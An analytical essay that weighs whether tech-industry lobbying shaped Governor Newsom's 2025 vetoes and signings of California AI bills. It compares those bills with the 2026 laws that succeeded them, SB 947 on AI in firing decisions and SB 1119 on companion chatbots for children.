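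Some people who liked the AB 1064 veto also linked it to Newsom's ambitions. The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI* welcomed the veto and argued that he was not about to crush the tech industry "as he eyes a presidential bid". Their agreement makes the theory more credible than if only his opponents held it, but it is still speculation about his motives.

A presidential campaign also gave Newsom reasons to sign strict bills. Protecting children from chatbots that encourage suicide is an easy policy to defend to voters. In a Times of San Diego article (2025) on SB 53 and the governor's prospects, Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, called Newsom a prominent candidate and said that "people want us to fight". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, thought Newsom wanted to look like a pro-growth reformer. Signing SB 53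 and SB 243 while vetoing AB 1064 fits that strategy well, but many other combinations of signatures and vetoes would fit it too.

The bill's supporters also had access to the governor's circle. In August, his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, joined Bauer-Kahan on a panel at an online child safety event held by Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California. She called regulation "essential" because "otherwise we're going to lose more kids", Lima-Strong reported. Newsom heard from both sides, though the industry outspent these groups.

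### The governor's office and SB 243

The amendments to SB 243 are better evidence of industry influence than the spending totals. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office was consulted on the late changes. Padilla, the bill's author, confirmed that he had been working "very collaboratively with the governor's office".

Late changes weakened SB 243. The Tech Oversight Project said the changes removed third-party audits, delayed some requirements and exempted products such as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support days before the final vote, and the paediatricians warned that the bill could become "an empty gesture".

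Two major trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, initially opposed both chatbot bills but came to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. SB 243 was milder, and Newsom's own office had helped write it. It made AB 1064 easier to veto, because Newsom could still say he had acted on chatbots.

It is unclear who asked for which change. The governor's office may have passed on the industry's requests, or it may have had its own doubts about the audits. Padilla's defence was that a bill needs the governor's signature "to have any protections at all". He also supported Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 and hoped Newsom would sign it along with SB 243, rather than treating SB 243 as a replacement.

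SB 243 did not satisfy the whole industry either. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both bills. Newsom signed SB 243 even though the American Innovators Network had asked him to veto it because it feared that small companies could not absorb the cost of lawsuits.

TechNet and the American Innovators Network (2025) both thanked Newsom for vetoing AB 1064, with TechNet praising his "thoughtful consideration" and the Network commending his leadership. These statements are weak evidence that industry pressure decided the veto, because lobby groups thank politicians for decisions they like whether or not their lobbying caused those decisions. Common Sense Media also thanked Newsom that day, for signing social media laws.

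The evidence of tech pressure is weaker for SB 7. Many of the bill's opponents were employers outside the tech industry, and CalChamber thanked Newsom for listening to "a broad, diverse coalition". If he vetoed SB 7 to please anyone, it was probably employers in general as much as the AI industry.

### The industry was split on SB 53

The industry was divided over SB 53, which complicates the accusation that Newsom signed it to please the industry. Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse the bill, and Meta called the law "a positive step". CalChamber, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Anthropic and Meta both belong to TechNet, so its position did not match that of all its members.

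Newsom's decision to overrule the trade groups is only weak evidence of independence, because SB 53 required little of the largest developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said in the Times of San Diego article that these developers believed their existing safety documents were "largely what is required". Nancy Pelosi, who had criticised SB 1047, said that SB 53 had moved "much closer to what we wanted". Signing it hurt Newsom's standing with the industry much less than signing SB 1047 would have.

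### Which tech bills did Newsom sign and veto?

Two roundups of Newsom's 2025 decisions, one by Williams and Tobin-Miyaji and one by Mithani (2025, *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*), together list 23 tech and privacy bills that he signed and six that he vetoed. By itself, this count is weak evidence about industry influence, because many of the 23 were uncontroversial or affected other groups, such as schools and police forces.

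The table below covers the 12 bills with a clear record of the industry's position. It combines the two roundups with the trade groups' letters and other reports. GigaLaw's *Calif. Age-Check Bill Supported by Tech Companies Signed Into Law* (2025) gives the companies' position on AB 1043.

| Bill | Subject | Industry's position | Newsom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Frontier AI safety | Split: Anthropic for, CalChamber and TechNet against | Signed |
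| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Split: CCIA and Chamber of Progress for, TechNet against | Signed |
| AB 1043 | Users' ages on devices and in app stores | Split: Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for, NetChoice against | Signed |
| SB 57 | Study of data centres' electricity use | Opposed a stricter version, which legislators then cut back | Signed |
| AB 1340 | Unions for rideshare drivers | Uber and Lyft made a deal in exchange for lower insurance requirements | Signed |
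| AB 56 | Social media warnings for minors | Against | Signed |
| AB 566 | Browser setting to stop the sale of personal data | Against | Signed |
| SB 7 | Software that manages workers | Against | Vetoed |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | Against | Vetoed |
| SB 771 | Social media platforms' liability for civil-rights violations | Against | Vetoed |
| SB 11 | Warnings on tools that can make deepfakes | Against | Vetoed |
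| AB 93 | Data centres' water use | Against | Vetoed |

The sixth bill Newsom vetoed, AB 274, would have limited how long data from licence-plate readers could be kept. He said it might impede police investigations, and neither roundup gives a tech industry position on it.

Newsom vetoed five of the seven bills that the industry clearly opposed. He signed all five bills on which companies were divided, had made a deal or had already won a weaker version. CalMatters similarly observed that the tech bills he signed were often ones advocates had negotiated with the companies.

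The two exceptions were substantial. AB 566 requires browsers to offer a single setting that tells every website not to sell or share the user's data, which threatens a source of income for online advertisers. CalMatters counted the law among the year's outright victories for supporters of regulation. AB 56's warnings must reappear after three hours of use and every hour after that, and the law applies to the kind of companies whose lobbyists Bauer-Kahan blamed for defeating her bill.

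Five vetoes out of seven is a strong pattern, but the sample is small and probably incomplete. The roundups do not give the industry's position on most of the other laws Newsom signed, such as SB 361 on data brokers, so he may have overruled companies more often than the table shows.

The pattern could also arise without industry influence, because companies are more likely to oppose costly or badly drafted bills, and governors are more likely to veto them. If Newsom had ignored lobbyists and judged each bill by its likely effect on California's economy, he might still have vetoed most of the same bills.

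## Do Newsom's 2026 decisions fit the criticism?

Newsom's 2026 decisions only partly fit the criticism. In September he signed successors to both vetoed bills, after legislators removed most of what he objected to in 2025. The new chatbot law is stricter than AB 1064 in several ways, and the main trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. But in the new workplace law, legislators also dropped protections that business groups had criticized and Newsom had not, including coverage of gig workers.

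### SB 947 and SB 7

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 947, McNerney's "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), keeps SB 7's ban on using software alone to discipline or fire people, but differs from SB 7 on most other points. No other state has a ban like this, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

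| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Firing by software alone | Illegal | Illegal |
| Firing mainly on software's advice | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision |
| Notice before using software | 30 days | None |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | None |
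| Notice after discipline or firing | Yes | Yes, stating that a human corroborated the output |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Illegal | Legal |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 7 would have let a manager read the software's output, look at the personnel file and fire the worker anyway. Under SB 947, an employer may not use the output if it can't corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. That is an improvement, but the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the software used. Suppose a faulty scanner records a warehouse worker as idle for two hours. A manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same two hours and could call the decision corroborated. SB 7 would have required the reviewer to look at any other relevant evidence too.

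SB 947 is easier to enforce in some respects than the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025). Once the state shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The penalty also grows with the number of violations, so an employer that unlawfully fired 200 people could owe $100,000. But SB 947 only allows the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law, whereas SB 7 would have required it. Workers still can't sue on their own.

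Two of the cuts removed provisions that Newsom had complained about in his veto message, the notices for innocuous tools and the rule on customer ratings. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, called the bill "significantly narrower" than SB 7 and described the change on ratings as a response to the veto.

By 2026 Newsom had dropped his other reason, waiting to see how the new privacy rules worked, although employers still did not have to comply with the part on automated decisions when he signed SB 947. Legislators had not fixed the overlap between the bill and those rules either. CDF Labor Law, an employment law firm, told employers in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the new duties would be "layered on top of the existing regulations". Either Newsom had changed his mind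 about waiting or it had never mattered much to him.

Legislators also made cuts that Newsom's veto message had not called for. In June, SB 947 still covered independent contractors and "deactivation", but the final law protects only employees. If the delivery driver whose app cuts her off because of a GPS fault is a contractor, the law doesn't protect her. The final law also gives workers a description of their data instead of a copy. This change and the exclusion of contractors met two complaints that CalChamber, but not Newsom, had made in 2025. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's opponents in June. The cuts look like concessions to employers, though they don't show who asked for them or whether Newsom made them a condition of signing.

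SB 947 also lost its ban on predicting workers' behaviour. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026), an employers' law firm's guide to the bill as introduced, said it targeted tools marketed as forecasting performance, staff turnover or misconduct. The final law only forbids employers from using software to "predict and take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. SB 7 had "or" instead of "and", which would have covered prediction alone. The committee's analysis describes Perceptryx, a product that flags groups of workers likely to unionise. An employer could arguably still use it under SB 947, as long as it didn't punish anyone as a result.

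The labour federation that sponsored both bills was nonetheless pleased. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said that SB 947 and three other workplace bills showed "how we can begin to put guardrails on AI at work", and added that unions would have to keep pushing for more (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The package Newsom signed that day also requires employers to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff.

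In June, a coalition of employers' groups that included CalChamber and TechNet opposed SB 947, arguing that the bill regulated "even low-risk applications" and undid many of the amendments to SB 7. The June version still covered contractors and required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, so the coalition's letter is weak evidence of how much its members disliked the final law.

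### SB 1119 and AB 1064

Newsom had signed SB 1119 on 10 September. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it and called it "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The comparison below uses the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | SB 1119 (signed 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful conversations | No access for minors unless the chatbot is "not foreseeably capable" of six harms | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour |
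| Time limits | None | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
| Imminent risk of suicide or self-harm | No required response | Alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Safety plan | None | Risk assessment, published policy and independent audits |
| State penalties | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, up to $5,000 if negligent and $15,000 if intentional |
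| Lawsuits by families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive damages |

SB 1119 drops AB 1064's "not foreseeably capable" test. A company with reasonable safeguards can comply even if its chatbot fails once in a million conversations, a defence that AB 1064 lacked. Foreseeability now matters mainly in the risk assessment, where companies must look for reasonably foreseeable harms to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. SB 1119 also replaces the vague item on validating a user's beliefs with a rule against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which allows a chatbot to tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real.

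This change addresses Newsom's objection, and it did not simply weaken the bill. SB 1119's list includes simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging emotional reliance and helping a child hide their chatbot use from parents. AB 1064 named none of these. SB 1119 is narrower on sexual content, since it refers to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, while AB 1064 covered sexually explicit interactions in general.

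The time limits apply by default to every child, and only a parent with a linked account can change them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records TechNet's objection that such rules would reach a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for school work. TechNet was right, because if that assistant counts as a companion chatbot and no parent has linked an account, the student can't use it for more than two hours a day. AB 1064 would not have limited how long a teenager could use a chatbot that passed the bill's test.

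Under the law, a chatbot operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can give the child a direct link to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable. The June version of the bill was stricter and required operators to notify linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. Some coverage made the final law sound stricter than it is. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

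Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must publish a child safety policy. They also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, although companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt until 2032. TechNet, which had fought audits, says legislators removed them from SB 243 in 2025 "following industry engagement", which confirms that the industry helped weaken that law. Newsom signed a bill in 2026 that restored the audit requirement.

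The law still gives companies a reason to exclude minors. An operator that bars children avoids the time limits, the audits and most of the other duties, though it must check users' ages and publicly explain how. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had already announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025, soon after the AB 1064 veto. SB 1119 could therefore lead some companies to exclude minors, as Newsom feared AB 1064 would, but a company that wants to keep its teenage users now has a realistic way to comply.

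SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties toward users known to be minors, and the repeal has no delayed start date. As a result, neither the old break reminders nor the new time limits appear to apply in the first half of 2027.

### The ballot measures and the support for SB 1119

SB 1119 grew out of a deal between opponents in the fight over AB 1064. Common Sense Media and OpenAI had each proposed a ballot measure on children and chatbots, and on 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* noted that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's similar bill in the previous session. Steyer, who had blamed the tech lobby for killing AB 1064, called the compromise "the strongest youth AI safety measure in the nation's history", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back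 Compromise California Measure* (2026).

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have amended the part of state law that SB 243 had created. It included age checks, parental controls, audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. Other child-safety groups disliked its contents and its origin. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California", and the advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The sponsors put it on hold, and legislators built SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill on its framework.

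OpenAI therefore helped shape the law's starting point. The ballot measures also made it riskier for the industry to simply block a bill, because voters can pass a measure without the governor. In April the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless amended but called it "an important step in the right direction". The business groups contrasted the ballot proposals with the Legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table".

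By July, Common Sense Media supported SB 1119, but CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet still wanted amendments, and the American Innovators Network thought the audits and risk assessments would cost start-ups too much. The final law gave them some of what they wanted. It requires audits every two years instead of annually, and it omits both the express right to punitive damages and a definition of "excessively sycophantic" that they had called subjective. In *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and her co-authors still described the law as the most comprehensive protection of its kind in the country.

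OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president for global policy, wrote to Newsom that it "establishes a strong framework" and that she hoped for chances to "improve key provisions" later. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had contacted the governor before the vote. On the Friday before the vote, legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo found it unclear whether Altman had anything to do with the change, though the timing is suggestive. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week.

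### Why did Newsom sign in 2026?

The most favourable explanation is that Newsom kept his word once legislators had fixed the drafting. SB 1119 supports this well. He had promised to work on a chatbot bill in 2026, and SB 1119, which he signed, removed the test he had objected to and added duties that AB 1064 lacked. New York's legislature did not share his objection, though, and passed a chatbot bill in 2026 that builds on AB 1064's language.

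SB 947 supports the explanation less well. Newsom had raised no substantive objection to requiring human review of firings, yet his veto delayed that rule by about 18 months, and the rule still doesn't cover gig workers who are contractors.

Critics could answer that Newsom signed what the industry had come to accept. OpenAI's endorsement and the late amendments fit this reading. Some of SB 1119's requirements also resemble what companies were already doing. OpenAI had announced linked parent accounts and alerts in September 2025, before the AB 1064 veto, and Meta announced daily time limits for teenagers days after the veto. But TechNet was still fighting the audits and the fixed time limits in the summer of 2026, and Newsom signed both into law.

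Public and union pressure had grown too. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies about suicide, grooming and other harms to children. Unions warned that their support in the 2028 presidential race would depend on AI policy. In May 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to prepare workers and businesses for disruption from AI. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53-14, a wider margin than SB 7's. When he signed the workplace bills, Newsom attacked President Trump for failing to pass comprehensive federal rules and said California had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). He would not say whether he was running for president.

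Another law Newsom signed on 10 September suggests his priorities had shifted. It makes social media companies either remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. EFF urged a veto because it thought the law would amount to a full ban for that age group, Lecher reported. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over the risk of a similar result. He could consistently hold that teenagers need to learn about AI more than they need social media, but he was clearly more willing in 2026 to risk shutting them out of a technology.

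Pressure alone can't explain the 2026 signings, because it was already strong in 2025, when AB 1064 passed both houses easily after Raine's death. The difference in 2026 was the combination of a workable legal test, a large AI company willing to endorse the bill, and a real prospect that voters would decide the issue through a ballot measure. The workplace bill had no comparable endorsement from a large employer and no ballot measure behind it, so union pressure and the narrower text probably mattered more there. The signings alone don't show how often Newsom sided with business in 2026, because that also depends on which bills he vetoed.
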